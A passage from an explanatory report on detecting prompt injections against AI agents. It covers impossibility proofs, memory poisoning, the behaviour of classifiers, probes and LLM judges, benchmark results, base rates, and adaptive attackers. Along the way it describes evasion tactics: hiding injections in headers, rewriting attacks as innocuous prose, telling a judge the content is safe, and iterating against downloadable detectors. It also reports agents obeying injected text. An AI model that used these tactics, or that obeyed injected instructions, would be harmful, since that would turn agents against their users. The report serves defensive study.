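The theorem assumes a pair of states that produce identical observations, which is a strong assumption. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that the theorem does not prove such a pair exists in every deployment. Their corollary is that if some pair exists for every set of checks the agent could have, no choice of checks avoids the problem. They argue informally that such pairs will persist, because attackers can invent an open-ended range of contexts while each check covers only some of them. The "always" in the paper's title, *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, is therefore a conjecture. An agent does not need to verify every claim it reads, so a payment agent that can reliably verify payees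 may have no such pair for payments, even if it cannot tell whether a client is really waiting.

### Proofs about an agent's memory

Some agents save notes in one session and read them in another, which gives attackers another way to hide where a text came from. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes an agent that reads a web page containing a planted request and saves a summary in its own words. Weeks later, the note looks like the agent's own, and the agent acts on it.

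Louck modelled this process with three memory slots and at most two sessions, and used a model-checking program to examine every state the model could reach. Any gate that relied on a note's content, or on a history of its origins that paraphrasing could erase, failed after three steps, in which the agent stored an untrusted note, paraphrased it and acted on it. Another gate fixed each note's authority according to its origin when the agent wrote it, and allowed an action based on an untrusted note only if two independent trusted sources confirmed it or the user freshly authorised it. This gate held in all 3,270 reachable states.

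The failure is a single possible sequence of events, so it doesn't show how often a content-based gate would fail in practice. The model also assumes that a twin can arise, because it builds in the step that makes an untrusted note look harmless. The successful gate also depends on the system correctly identifying the channel each text arrives on. Louck notes that if an attacker takes over a trusted channel, its output gets the wrong label.

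*SMSR* (2026) has a related result for filters that decide which stored notes an agent sees. If a filter is deterministic and considers only content, an attacker can append a false claim to a long note on the right topic. The claim hardly changes the note's embedding, the vector that represents its meaning, so the note still passes a test of similarity to the agent's query. This is a worst-case result about one attack, and the paper limits it to deterministic filters. The text-only bound also covers pipelines that make random choices, because its proof uses only each text's chance of admission.

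### How common are legitimate twins?

None of these proofs answers that question, and none shows that detectors are useless against text with no twin. If forged texts differ reliably from genuine ones, the TV is close to 1 and the text-only bound allows a nearly perfect detector.

Fei and colleagues, Pant and colleagues, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian do not estimate the total variation distance between genuine and forged documents for any real workload. It probably varies a lot with what users delegate. Someone planting a payment request can imitate any genuine bill when the user has asked the agent to pay whatever is due, but has nothing genuine to imitate when she has only asked about her spending.

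Counting today's attacks would not settle the question either, because the relevant distribution of attacks is the one an attacker could choose when careful imitation is worth the effort.

### Information that removes the limit

The limit disappears when the decision can use something that differs between genuine and forged cases. Suppose a check on the sender confirms 99 per cent of genuine bills and mistakenly confirms 1 per cent of forged ones. Even if the bills have identical wording, the TV between the full inputs (the text plus the check's result) is at least 0.98, and a rule that admits only confirmed bills passes the same shares of each.

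Authenticating the user's messages is not enough when the user relies on a document, such as a bill, to name the payee. Fei and colleagues prove that the text-only bound still holds, because the user's authenticated words are the same whether the bill is genuine or forged. The system has to authenticate the source of the bill, for example through signed tool outputs. If the user types the account number herself, the system does not need to trust the bill for the payee.

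Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian list other remedies, including cryptographic proof of the sender's identity, asking the user, and checking claims against external records. Only the first tracks who wrote the text. Looking up a company's registered account number tests whether the bill is correct, whoever wrote it, and asking the user obtains authority directly from her. The impossibility proofs therefore show that deciding about a twin requires information from outside the text, but not that this information must be a record of sources.

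The system has to consult a source that the forger cannot alter. A supplier directory that anyone can edit would not help, because the forger could add the false account number there too.

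## What do injection detectors respond to?

The differences a detector uses to tell injected text from harmless text depend on its training examples. Its makers usually know which examples are injections because they or other researchers planted them. The detector's input doesn't include this information, so training favours whatever features tend to go with the label, even if they have nothing to do with who was entitled to make the request.

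### Fine-tuned classifiers

Developers build a fine-tuned classifier by training a small existing language model further on labelled texts until it gives each new text a probability of being an attack. The security company Protect AI trained Microsoft's DeBERTa model to classify English text as harmless or injected. According to Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, the injections come from public datasets and from examples the company wrote after studying research papers, security competitions and user feedback. When a user called timesler asked for more detail in *Details of training dataset(s)*, a company representative replied that Protect AI balances transparency with confidentiality, so outsiders can't check exactly which texts counted as injections.

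Protect AI reports that its classifier was 99.93 per cent accurate on the company's own evaluation data and 95.25 per cent accurate on 20,000 prompts from datasets it had not been trained on. Almost all the errors on those 20,000 prompts were false alarms. The company advises against scanning system prompts because the classifier wrongly flags them as injections. A system prompt consists of instructions from a party entitled to give them, so the classifier apparently responds to instructions in general.

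### How Meta redefined the positive class

Meta's first Prompt Guard, released in 2024, classified text as benign, jailbreak or injection. A jailbreak was an explicit attempt to override the system prompt or the model's training, and an injection was any command that seemed out of place or any instruction directed at a language model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the paper that introduced the classifier, defines an indirect injection differently, as third-party data containing instructions that a model inadvertently executes as user commands. That definition depends on who wrote the text and what the model does with it, but the classifier's input doesn't include this information.

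Meta leaves it to developers to account for a text's source, which the classifier isn't given. The model card for Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* recommends filtering third-party text with both the injection and jailbreak labels, but users' messages with only the jailbreak label, since users need freedom to instruct the model. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) likewise rules out the injection label for users' own dialogue. The harness therefore has to identify the channel a text came from before it can choose a filter.

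Even on third-party text, the label did not separate legitimate instructions from injected ones. In a code example on the model card, a tool output with an instruction to send the user to a website to reset a password scores 0.97, while one that reports a successful login scores 0.02. A genuine password service could return the first output. Meta acknowledges that the same prompt can be benign or malicious depending on the application.

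*PromptShield* (2025), a paper on detecting injections, reports that the classifier also applied the injection label to "hello!", which contains no command. It adds that the classifier's developers recommended the jailbreak label as closer to what most people mean by prompt injection. Meta had assumed that third-party text would contain nothing resembling dialogue, so the injection label may have come to cover anything that reads like a chat message.

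Meta dropped the injection label in Prompt Guard 2, released in 2025. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* explains that trying to detect any text that might cause unintended instruction-following proved "too broad to be useful". The developer documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, calls the removal a simplification. The new classifier has two labels and counts text as malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work. Typical examples assign the model a new role or imitate the formatting of internal prompts. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) describes such techniques as explicit, repetitive and rich in patterns, which makes them easier to detect.

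Detection was much better on the narrower task. In Meta's private test, at a threshold that flags 1 per cent of harmless prompts, the first Prompt Guard caught 21.2 per cent of direct jailbreaks and the larger of the two new models caught 97.5 per cent. Meta credits a new training objective that reliably gives the highest scores to prompts similar to known attacks.

The drawback is that the label excludes requests for unauthorised actions, such as the strangers' invitations to reply in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paired emails, unless they try to override something. Meta still presents the new models as detectors of prompt injection in the broad sense.

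### Language models as judges, and linear probes

Developers can also prompt a general-purpose language model to judge whether a text contains an injection. One such prompt, in *PromptShield*, defines prompt injection as overriding the original instructions with special user input and requires an answer of 1 or 0. This method needs no labeled examples, so what the model flags depends on the prompt's definition and how the model interprets it. A judge that receives only a document has to infer what the original instructions were.

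A linear probe scores a hidden state of the agent's own model by multiplying each number in it by a learned weight and adding the results. This takes little extra compute because the model has already computed the hidden states. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports that Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products. The standard method the paper examines counts a moment as positive if the agent has just read a tool output containing planted text, whether or not the agent then obeys it.

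| Detector | What it reads | What counts as a positive |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI's classifier | A text | A text from the company's collection of injections, part of it undisclosed |
| Prompt Guard 1, injection label | A text | An out-of-place command, or an instruction aimed at a language model |
| Prompt Guard 2 | A text | An explicit attempt to override earlier instructions |
| Language model as judge | A text and a definition | Whatever the model takes the definition to cover |
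| Standard linear probe | The agent's hidden state | The latest tool output contains planted text |

None of these labels is defined by whether the author was allowed to request the action. The probe's label comes closest, because Kale and Vishwanath define an injection as text that asks the agent for something other than what its user requested. The hidden state also reflects the whole conversation, so the probe could in principle use the user's request.

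### One threshold carried across five test sets

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested Protect AI's classifier and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 (86 million and 22 million parameters). Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1 per cent of the harmless prompts in a public collection of direct prompts, then kept it fixed on every other test set. Biswas also used an open language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a judge under the same rule.

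Biswas appended two kinds of instruction to emails and tables in the test sets. Harmful instructions insert a scam or misinformation into the model's reply. Hijacks change the form of the reply, for example by encoding it or replacing words with emoji, without adding anything harmful. The table gives the percentage of attacks each detector missed, and its last row gives the percentage of harmless prompts each detector flagged.

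| Test set | Protect AI | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | 54.8 | 53.2 | 83.7 | 31.2 |
| Harmful instruction in a document | 65.0 | 21.7 | 90.0 | 46.7 |
| Hijack in a document | 69.3 | 69.3 | 96.7 | 80.5 |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6 | 1.0 | 8.3 | 8.1 |
| False alarms on harmless prompts with trigger words | 46.0 | 19.2 | 13.0 | 2.9 |

All four detectors caught most jailbreaks and missed most hijacks. Protect AI lists the jailbreak collection among its classifier's training data, so the classifier had probably seen many of those examples.

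The detectors also gave the missed attacks very low scores. Biswas measured this with a severity score, the average of 1 minus the attack probability over all missed attacks, which was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to measure it. Biswas points out that this is partly because the thresholds were low. Any attack that Prompt Guard 2 misses at a threshold of 0.004 must have a severity above 0.996. But the missed attacks did not cluster just under the thresholds, since their average scores were only about 0.001 to 0.007. A system that sent uncertain cases to a person would therefore let these attacks through without review.

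The three classifiers still missed nearly all hijacks after Biswas reset each one's threshold to flag 1 per cent of the harmless documents. Protect AI's classifier missed 99.3 per cent, and the Prompt Guard models missed 96 and 100 per cent. The harmless documents scored about as high as the attacked ones, and the classifiers' AUROC on hijacks was between 0.42 and 0.63. The judge's AUROC on hijacks was 0.91, so it ranked the attacks above harmless documents fairly well, and its misses came mostly from a threshold set on the wrong kind of text.

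These tests used only 60 harmful instructions and 150 hijacks, all placed at the end of documents from one collection. The median input was just 19 tokens long, so the results may not carry over to long emails.

Deciding which instructions to count as attacks was difficult. Biswas first counted every instruction in the collection, then dropped those that a detector would arguably be right to ignore, such as a request to recommend a book. The paper also gives translating a reply as an example of a harmless instruction, but keeps translation among the hijacks. Either choice is defensible, because a request for a translation is an injection only if it didn't come from someone entitled to make it.

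### Harmful wording or a command in the wrong place?

Biswas tested whether the classifiers respond to a command being inside a document by scoring harmful instructions and harmlessly worded hijacks, each on its own and then inside a document. The table gives the average attack probability.

| Detector | Hijack alone | Hijack in a document | Harmful instruction alone | Harmful instruction in a document |
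|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

The score fell in five of the six comparisons when the instructions were placed inside a document, and in the sixth it rose but stayed near zero. A detector that responded to misplaced commands would have scored the instructions higher there.

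Biswas concludes that the detectors respond to harmful content. This fits the larger Prompt Guard model, which scored harmful instructions well above hijacks. Protect AI's classifier scored hijacks higher when the instructions stood alone, so it seems to respond to bare commands and miss those surrounded by ordinary text. A further test supports this. With 600 characters of surrounding text, the same instructions scored an average of 0.007 inside a coherent document and 0.600 inside meaningless padding.

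Biswas also added a sentence to each attack telling the detector that the content was safe. Protect AI's classifier and the larger Prompt Guard model then caught many more attacks, probably because the sentence added wording typical of injections. The judge missed more, which suggests it partly followed the sentence. Attackers can also exploit sensitivity to wording to avoid detection, and Biswas found that automatically rewriting attacks as innocuous prose raised the classifiers' miss rates.

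### Position and length of the conversation

Probes read the state of a model that has processed the entire conversation, which might seem to give them an advantage, and they nearly always do well in the standard evaluation. Kale and Vishwanath built a standard probe for each of six open models, using about 23,000 AgentDojo runs per model, and the probes reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00.

They then trained a simple classifier that does not use the model. Its input is seven numbers, four describing the position in the conversation and three giving the lengths of the prompt and tool outputs. It reached 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it was trained on and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. This is possible because the negative examples in the standard data are other moments in attacked conversations. Injections arrive at predictable points and make tool outputs longer, so a probe can score well by detecting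 position and length.

To remove these cues, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with other versions of the same point in the same task. One version left out the planted text, so in the banking task it was just the ordinary bill. Another, a look-alike, kept the attack's formatting, including a false signature in the user's name, but contained only a harmless notice. They also tested harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, and attacks without the special formatting.

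In applications they had been trained on, the standard probes flagged a median of 80 per cent of clean copies, 98 per cent of look-alikes and 90 per cent of instructions to people at the default threshold of 0.5. Kale and Vishwanath then added clean copies, look-alikes and plainly worded attacks to the training data. The next table gives the median percentage flagged across the six models. All the results use the same type of classifier, to isolate the effect of the added data.

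| Applications | Training data | Clean copies | Look-alikes | Instructions to people | Plainly worded attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | Standard | 59 | 95 | 81 | 97 |
| Seen in training | With matched examples | 17 | 11 | 33 | 96 |
| New | Standard | 39 | 81 | 58 | 89 |
| New | With matched examples | 6 | 10 | 15 | 58 |

In familiar applications, the matched examples removed most false alarms and barely reduced detection. The clean copies mainly corrected the reliance on position, and the look-alikes mainly that on formatting. The same data also cut false alarms on look-alikes from 81 to 4 per cent for a filter that only counts words in the latest tool output.

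In new applications, the improved probe caught more attacks than the standard probes on two models and slightly fewer on two others. At a threshold that flags 5 per cent of clean copies, it caught 96 per cent of attacks on Qwen3-8B, against 78 per cent for the standard probes, but only 31 per cent on Qwen3.5-9B, against 23 per cent. The standard probes stopped more of the attacks that had fooled the agent, a median of 87 per cent against 74, when each threshold was set to flag only 1 per cent of the new application's normal tool outputs. A threshold that strict is higher than most clean copies score, so it hides much of the reliance on position.

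Kale and Vishwanath did not test attackers who try to make the hidden states look harmless. Their attacks also reuse one account or address per application, and a probe may have learned some of those strings.

### Is an injection present, or is it in control?

Even a probe that responds only to injected text may be a poor predictor of whether the agent will obey it. Gupta and Tembey treat detecting injected text and predicting obedience as different targets. They compared five ways of reading a model's internal state, scoring successful and failed attacks separately against the same harmless prompts. The table gives the AUROC for each.

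| Method | What it measures | Qwen, succeeded | Qwen, failed | Gemma, succeeded | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Difference between clean and injected prompts | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | Attack-related concepts in the hidden states | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | Attention shifting away from the user's instruction | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
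| Role probe | Resemblance of outside text to a system prompt | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | Whether the agent has just read an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and J-Lens separated failed attacks from harmless text better than they separated successful attacks from it. Gupta and Tembey suggest that the model can easily recognise and therefore refuse a blunt injection, while a subtler one leaves a weaker trace and affects the reply more. The exposure probe complicates this explanation, because its training label also marks only whether an injection is present, yet it ranked successful attacks higher than failed ones. Kale and Vishwanath's probes, which follow the same method, showed a similar pattern in new applications, where the agent had ignored most of the attacks they missed.

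Other work that Gupta and Tembey cite supports the same conclusion. A detector trained on the presence of injections reached an AUROC of 1.000 across six models, but its score reached only 0.707 when used to predict which attacks would succeed. A probe trained on attack success reached 0.953. Other researchers examined 634 Qwen3-8B turns in which a probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47 per cent of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but did not act defensively.

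The comparison covers only two models, and Gupta and Tembey adapted the methods to one prompt format. Successful and failed attacks may also differ in wording or length.

Even a probe that perfectly measured whether outside text controls an agent would not measure whether that text has the authority to do so. If a user tells her agent to do what her accountant's email asks, a high score for outside control would be correct, but the agent's action would be legitimate. The harmless examples that Gupta and Tembey publish don't include a case like this. They ask for a summary or a list of facts, so a high score would be wrong in all of them.

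### What better training data can repair

Matched examples work when researchers already know which shortcut to remove. The look-alikes in Kale and Vishwanath's training data all used one attack format. In familiar applications, the improved probe flagged 11 per cent of harmless notices in that format. It flagged 49 per cent of those in two other formats, still far fewer than the 92 per cent that the same classifier flagged after standard training. Kale and Vishwanath recommend adding look-alikes in every format, which would probably help until attackers use a new one.

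Better training data could also help the text classifiers. Biswas recommends training them to recognise injected commands whether or not the wording is harmful. The judge's AUROC of 0.91 on hijacks suggests that the text contains useful evidence that the classifiers miss.

The text-only bound limits what better data can achieve when a forged request copies a genuine one. In Kale and Vishwanath's banking example, the clean bill asks for payment by bank transfer, and the attack asks for a different transfer with an unrelated purpose, so a probe can learn the difference from the content. If the attacker had changed only the account number in the genuine request, the probe would have little to learn from. Researchers could add pairs like that to the training set, with nearly identical texts labelled harmless and injected. But standard training pushes a classifier's score towards the share of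 attacks among the texts it cannot tell apart. If a quarter of those bills were forged, the best score for every one of them would be 0.25, and more examples would only make that figure more accurate.

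## How many injections do detectors stop in practice, and at what cost in false alarms?

The best detectors now catch well over 90 per cent of the injections that researchers collect from real websites, but they also flag between 1 and 15 per cent of harmless pages. If injections are rare, even a detector that flags only 1 per cent of harmless pages raises far more false alarms than it catches injections.

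### What developers report

Anthropic publishes attack success rates in its system cards, the test reports that accompany its models. One test puts an agent in a web browser, plants injections in 129 environments and measures the share of attempts that succeed. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that without safeguards this share was 3.7 per cent for Claude Opus 5, down from 31.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. The table compares these rates, in per cent, with older ones from VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* and from Anthropic's launch of its Chrome extension.

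| Model | Setting | What the rate counts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Chrome extension | Each attack by an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | At least one success by the 200th attempt | 78.6 | 57.1 |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser | Each attempt | 31.5 | 0.5 |
| Opus 5 | Browser | Each attempt | 3.7 | 0 |

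The zero comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The article doesn't mention safeguards, but the zero must be the rate with them switched on. No successes in 129 environments is an excellent result, but a tester would see it one time in 20 even if the true rate were 2.3 per cent, and that assumes the environments resemble real attacks.

Anthropic's safeguards stopped about 98 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked against Opus 4.8. On the Chrome extension, an earlier set cut the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 only from 8.0 to 7.6 per cent. The published rates cover the safeguards as a whole, so they don't show how much a detector contributed.

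Much of the recent progress came from the models themselves. Without safeguards, Claude Sonnet 5 followed about 1 per cent of the browser attacks, while the more powerful Mythos 5 followed 29.7 per cent with extended thinking (reasoning at length before acting). According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, it matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test the company reports.

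Anthropic reported all these figures itself. It also chose the environments, built the safeguards and, for the Chrome extension, built the attacker. The Decoder reports that on the security firm Gray Swan's own benchmark, attackers allowed 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5 per cent against Opus 4.8.

OpenAI's figures are hard to compare with these because its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks on connectors, the links between the model and outside services, and, as VentureBeat notes, gives a robustness score instead of an attack rate. Google's engineers test Chrome's browsing agent on thousands of simulated websites. *Mirror Dimension for Agents* explains that the sites use real addresses because an obvious test address led the model to treat the site as a possible test. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach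 to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

### What attackers put on public web pages

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages, for injections that real people had planted. Searching for typical phrases mostly found harmless pages, such as research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. Google therefore used the phrases only to pick candidates, then had its Gemini model judge whether the suspicious text belonged to the page's own narrative, and checked the results by hand.

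Most of what remained was crude. Some site owners had planted pranks, others wanted AI summaries to promote their business, and others tried to keep AI agents away. Google classed one group as helpful because the owners only wanted summaries to include relevant context. A few pages tried to steal data or delete a reader's files, but these looked like individuals' experiments and didn't use the advanced methods security researchers had published. Malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive omits most social media, and the scan would have missed a well-disguised request because it looked only for known phrases.

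*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang et al., 2026) surveys injections on web pages and finds that site owners hide most of them from human readers. According to a commentary by trackr.live, only 236 of roughly 15,400 were plainly visible on the page. About half were in HTTP headers, the technical fields a server sends with a page, so a detector that reads only the page would miss them. An agent would miss them too, unless its browsing tool passes the headers on. trackr.live warns that the collection mixes a broad sweep with pages that other tools had already flagged as suspicious, so these shares don't describe the web as a whole.

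### BrowseSafe++

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the AI search company Perplexity and two American universities, is the largest test of detectors on real injections. It contains 38,675 pairs of web pages, and in 32,187 of them the injection comes from a page that a browser agent read in ordinary use between September 2025 and September 2026. Chen and colleagues kept each injection word for word and rewrote the page around it to protect privacy. The second page in each pair is the same page without the injection, so a detector can't score well by learning which topics or layouts tend to go with attacks.

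The collection began with about 1.15 million pages. The agent's own classifier had flagged 603,000, and the rest matched one of 25 text patterns. After removing duplicates, the researchers had three language models judge each page twice, and kept a page if at least four of the six votes were that it contained an instruction meant to redirect the agent. This left 58,036 pages, or 5.3 per cent of those judged. Even if the classifier had flagged all of them, about nine in ten of its alarms would have been false by the models' judgement. Its makers may have set it to flag pages on weak evidence, but data on a detector's alarms in real use are rare.

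The benchmark's selection also favours injections that are easier to detect, because it included one only if some tool had already flagged it and most of the votes then confirmed it. A forged bill that reads like a genuine one would rarely be included.

Chen and colleagues tested sixteen general-purpose models as detectors, along with BrowseSafe-Guard, a pair of small detectors they had trained on other pages from the same collection. They presented the pages as HTML, the code of a web page, and as Markdown, a plainer text version. Half the test pages contain an injection, so the share of attacks caught can be calculated from the reported accuracy and false-positive rates. The table shows a selection, with all figures in percentages.

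| Detector | HTML: attacks caught | HTML: false alarms | Markdown: attacks caught | Markdown: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98 | 1.4 | 94 | 7.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97 | 14.3 | 97 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 21.0 | 97 | 21.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99 | 25.3 | 98 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80 | 4.0 | 77 | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98 | 66.9 | 94 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 1.4 | 16 | 6.5 |

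Among the general-purpose models, those that caught nearly every attack also flagged at least one in seven harmless pages, while Opus 5.5 had few false alarms but missed about a fifth of the attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard did much better on both missed attacks and false alarms, and it costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, against $19 to $181 for the frontier models. Its training rewarded it for scoring each attacked page above its clean copy, which is similar to the matched examples that improved Kale and Vishwanath's probes. But its training and test data came from the same collection, so it may do worse on new kinds of injection.

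What a detector catches depends on the format in which the agent reads a page, even though every version contains the full injection. Switching from HTML to Markdown lowered the share caught by 4 percentage points for crude attacks that tell the agent to ignore its instructions, but by 14 to 16 points for some subtler types, such as text that tries to change the agent's preferences. One open model, GPT-OSS 20B, caught 74 per cent of attacks in its best single version and 88 per cent when a flag on any of three versions counted, but false alarms from the three versions add up too. On screenshots, BrowseSafe-Guard flagged 6 per cent of harmless pages, while the best general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, flagged 28 per cent.

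In about a quarter of the pairs, the injection and the page are in different languages, most often an English injection on a non-English page. A detector could use that mismatch as a clue, but an attacker could easily remove it.

Chen and colleagues also had fifteen of the models carry out a user's task on the attacked pages. In 74 per cent of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page when asked to classify it. Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about a fifth of the pages. These results are a good reason to run a detector as a separate step before the agent acts.

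### A million tool outputs

Suppose a company's agents read a million tool outputs, 100 of which contain an attack. The company's detector catches 95 per cent of attacks and flags 1 per cent of harmless texts, rates about as good as any in the table.

| | 100 attacks | 10,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 95 | 9,500 |
| Attacks missed | 5 | 500 |
| Harmless outputs | 999,900 | 990,000 |
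| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,900 |
| Share of alarms that are real attacks | 0.9% | 49% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. With 100 attacks, a person checking the alarms would review about 106 for each real attack. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag at most one in about 10,500 harmless outputs.

If a share π of outputs are attacks, and a detector catches a share *r* of them while flagging a share *f* of harmless outputs, the share of alarms that are real is π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*). When attacks are rare, most alarms are false.

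At the HTML rates from BrowseSafe++ and with 100 attacks, BrowseSafe-Guard would raise about 13,500 false alarms and GPT-6 Astra about 143,000. Everyday browsing may produce fewer, because the harmless test pages are copies of pages where someone had planted an injection, and such pages may contain more instruction-like text than most.

Neither web survey shows how often an agent encounters an injection, and the rate surely varies by channel. A public inbox receives more hostile text than a firm's own file store, and the rate may jump for a few days during a phishing campaign.

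The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does next. Logging the alarm for later does little harm, but stopping the agent means the user loses a task, and tasks often involve many pages. If an agent reads 20 harmless pages per task and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being flagged, 18 per cent of tasks will hit at least one false alarm. At Astra's false alarm rate of 14.3 per cent, 95 per cent of tasks would. The real shares would be somewhat lower because false alarms cluster on certain kinds of page.

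### A hundred attempts

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 1 per cent success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

Attempts can fairly be treated as independent when the outcome of each depends on something new, for example when the same email reaches many users whose agents are doing different tasks. The assumption is poor when an attacker resends the same text to a detector that always gives it the same score, because if the detector catches the first copy, it will catch the rest.

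Two sets of published results can be compared with the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that Gray Swan tested Opus 4.5 with up to 100 attempts. Chen and colleagues first ran each injection unchanged, then let a language model revise it after each failure, for up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks.

| Agent and number of attempts | Success on one attempt | Formula | Measured |
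|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, 10 attempts | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, 100 attempts | 4.7% | 99% | 63% |
| Sonnet 5, 64 attempts | 2.05% | 73% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5, 64 attempts | 0.49% | 27% | 65.2% |

The formula was close for ten attempts on Opus 4.5 but predicted far too high a success rate for 100, probably because an average rate hides differences between situations. In the extreme case, an agent that always fails in 1 per cent of situations and never in the rest has an average failure rate of 1 per cent, and 100 attempts in the same situation don't raise it. VentureBeat reports a real difference between situations for Opus 4.6. All 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, but in a graphical interface the first attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time.

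The formula greatly underestimated the attacker's success against GPT-5.5, because the attacker learned from each failure. Across all seven agents that Chen and colleagues attacked this way, the success rate rose from 0.5–4 per cent to 31–95 per cent. Attacks that had to make the agent change something, such as by sending a message, were harder than those that only had to change its answer, and succeeded on 8 per cent of tasks against Sonnet 5 and 29 per cent against GPT-5.5.

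An attacker who doesn't care who the victims are doesn't need the attempts to be independent. If each of 100,000 emails has a 1 per cent chance of success, the expected number of successes is 1,000, even if the outcomes are correlated.

### Spam and payments

A spam filter that misses 1 message in 100 does little harm, because the user deletes the stray message and the sender gains almost nothing. But a missed payment injection may move thousands of dollars to an account from which the bank can't recover them.

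A defender of detection can answer that only the expected loss matters. In an invented example, the company with a million tool outputs and 100 attacks has an agent that obeys one in ten of the injections it reads. Each theft costs $2,000, and each false alarm costs $1 of somebody's time. Without a detector, the company expects to lose $20,000 to ten thefts. With the detector, it expects half a theft, or $1,000, plus $9,999 in false alarms. The detector saves about $9,000, and the company could insure against the remaining thefts. If there were only ten attacks, the company would expect to lose $2,000 without the detector, and the detector's false alarms would cost about five times as much as the thefts it prevented.

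This reasoning holds as long as the number of attacks and the size of each loss stay fixed, but the number of attacks depends on whether they are profitable. Anthropic measured a 0.5 per cent attack success rate for Opus 4.8 with safeguards. At that rate, if each success brings in $2,000, an attempt is worth $10 on average. An email costs far less than that to send, so a thief can profit by sending more, and the expected loss grows with the volume. Detection alone would make attacks unprofitable only if it pushed the success rate below the cost of an attempt divided by the gain from a success. Spammers also have an incentive to send more, but they gain so little from each success that a modest filter can be enough.

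The size of the loss is easier for the company to control. A bank that caps an agent's transfers at $50 a day and can reverse them for a week limits the loss from any missed injection, and it can reasonably treat the remaining losses as it treats card fraud. A small firm whose agent can move its entire balance in one transfer has no such limit, and a low average loss across the bank's customers does little to help a firm that loses everything. Refunds also can't undo the disclosure of medical records that an agent has already sent to a stranger.

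## What happens to detectors when the attacker adapts to them?

Detectors stop far fewer injections when the attacker writes them to evade the detector and revises them after each failure. In a 2025 test, PIGuard blocked a standard attack in every scenario, but an adaptive attacker eventually succeeded in 71 per cent of the same scenarios.

### Static and adaptive tests

A static test runs a fixed list of attacks against a defence and counts how many succeed. It is easy to run and lets researchers compare defences on the same texts. But as *AutoPI* (2026) points out, it measures robustness only to the attacks on that list, and real attackers don't limit themselves to a fixed set.

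An attack can be new and carefully optimised without being adaptive. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's researchers optimised injections against Gemini 2.0 with no defence in place, then replayed them against each defence. They call this a non-adaptive test, because the attacks were not optimised against the defences.

*PIPETTE* (2026) distinguishes defence-adaptive attacks, which take account of the particular defence, from iterative-adaptive attacks, which use feedback from earlier attempts. Some tests include only one of these. Gupta and Tembey strengthened their attacks by observing how the target model responded, but their attacker never received the detectors' scores, so the results don't show how well the detectors would work against someone trying to evade them. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, gives the attacker no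 feedback and leaves adaptive attackers out of its scope.

Security engineers normally assume that the attacker knows how a defence works and lacks only secrets such as keys. They do so because designs leak, attackers can buy the product, and a vendor can replace a key much faster than a design. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) cites Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 article on military cryptography for this assumption. Anyone can download Protect AI's classifier or Meta's Prompt Guard, test draft injections on it privately, and send the victim only one that passed.

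### Eight defences on two small agents

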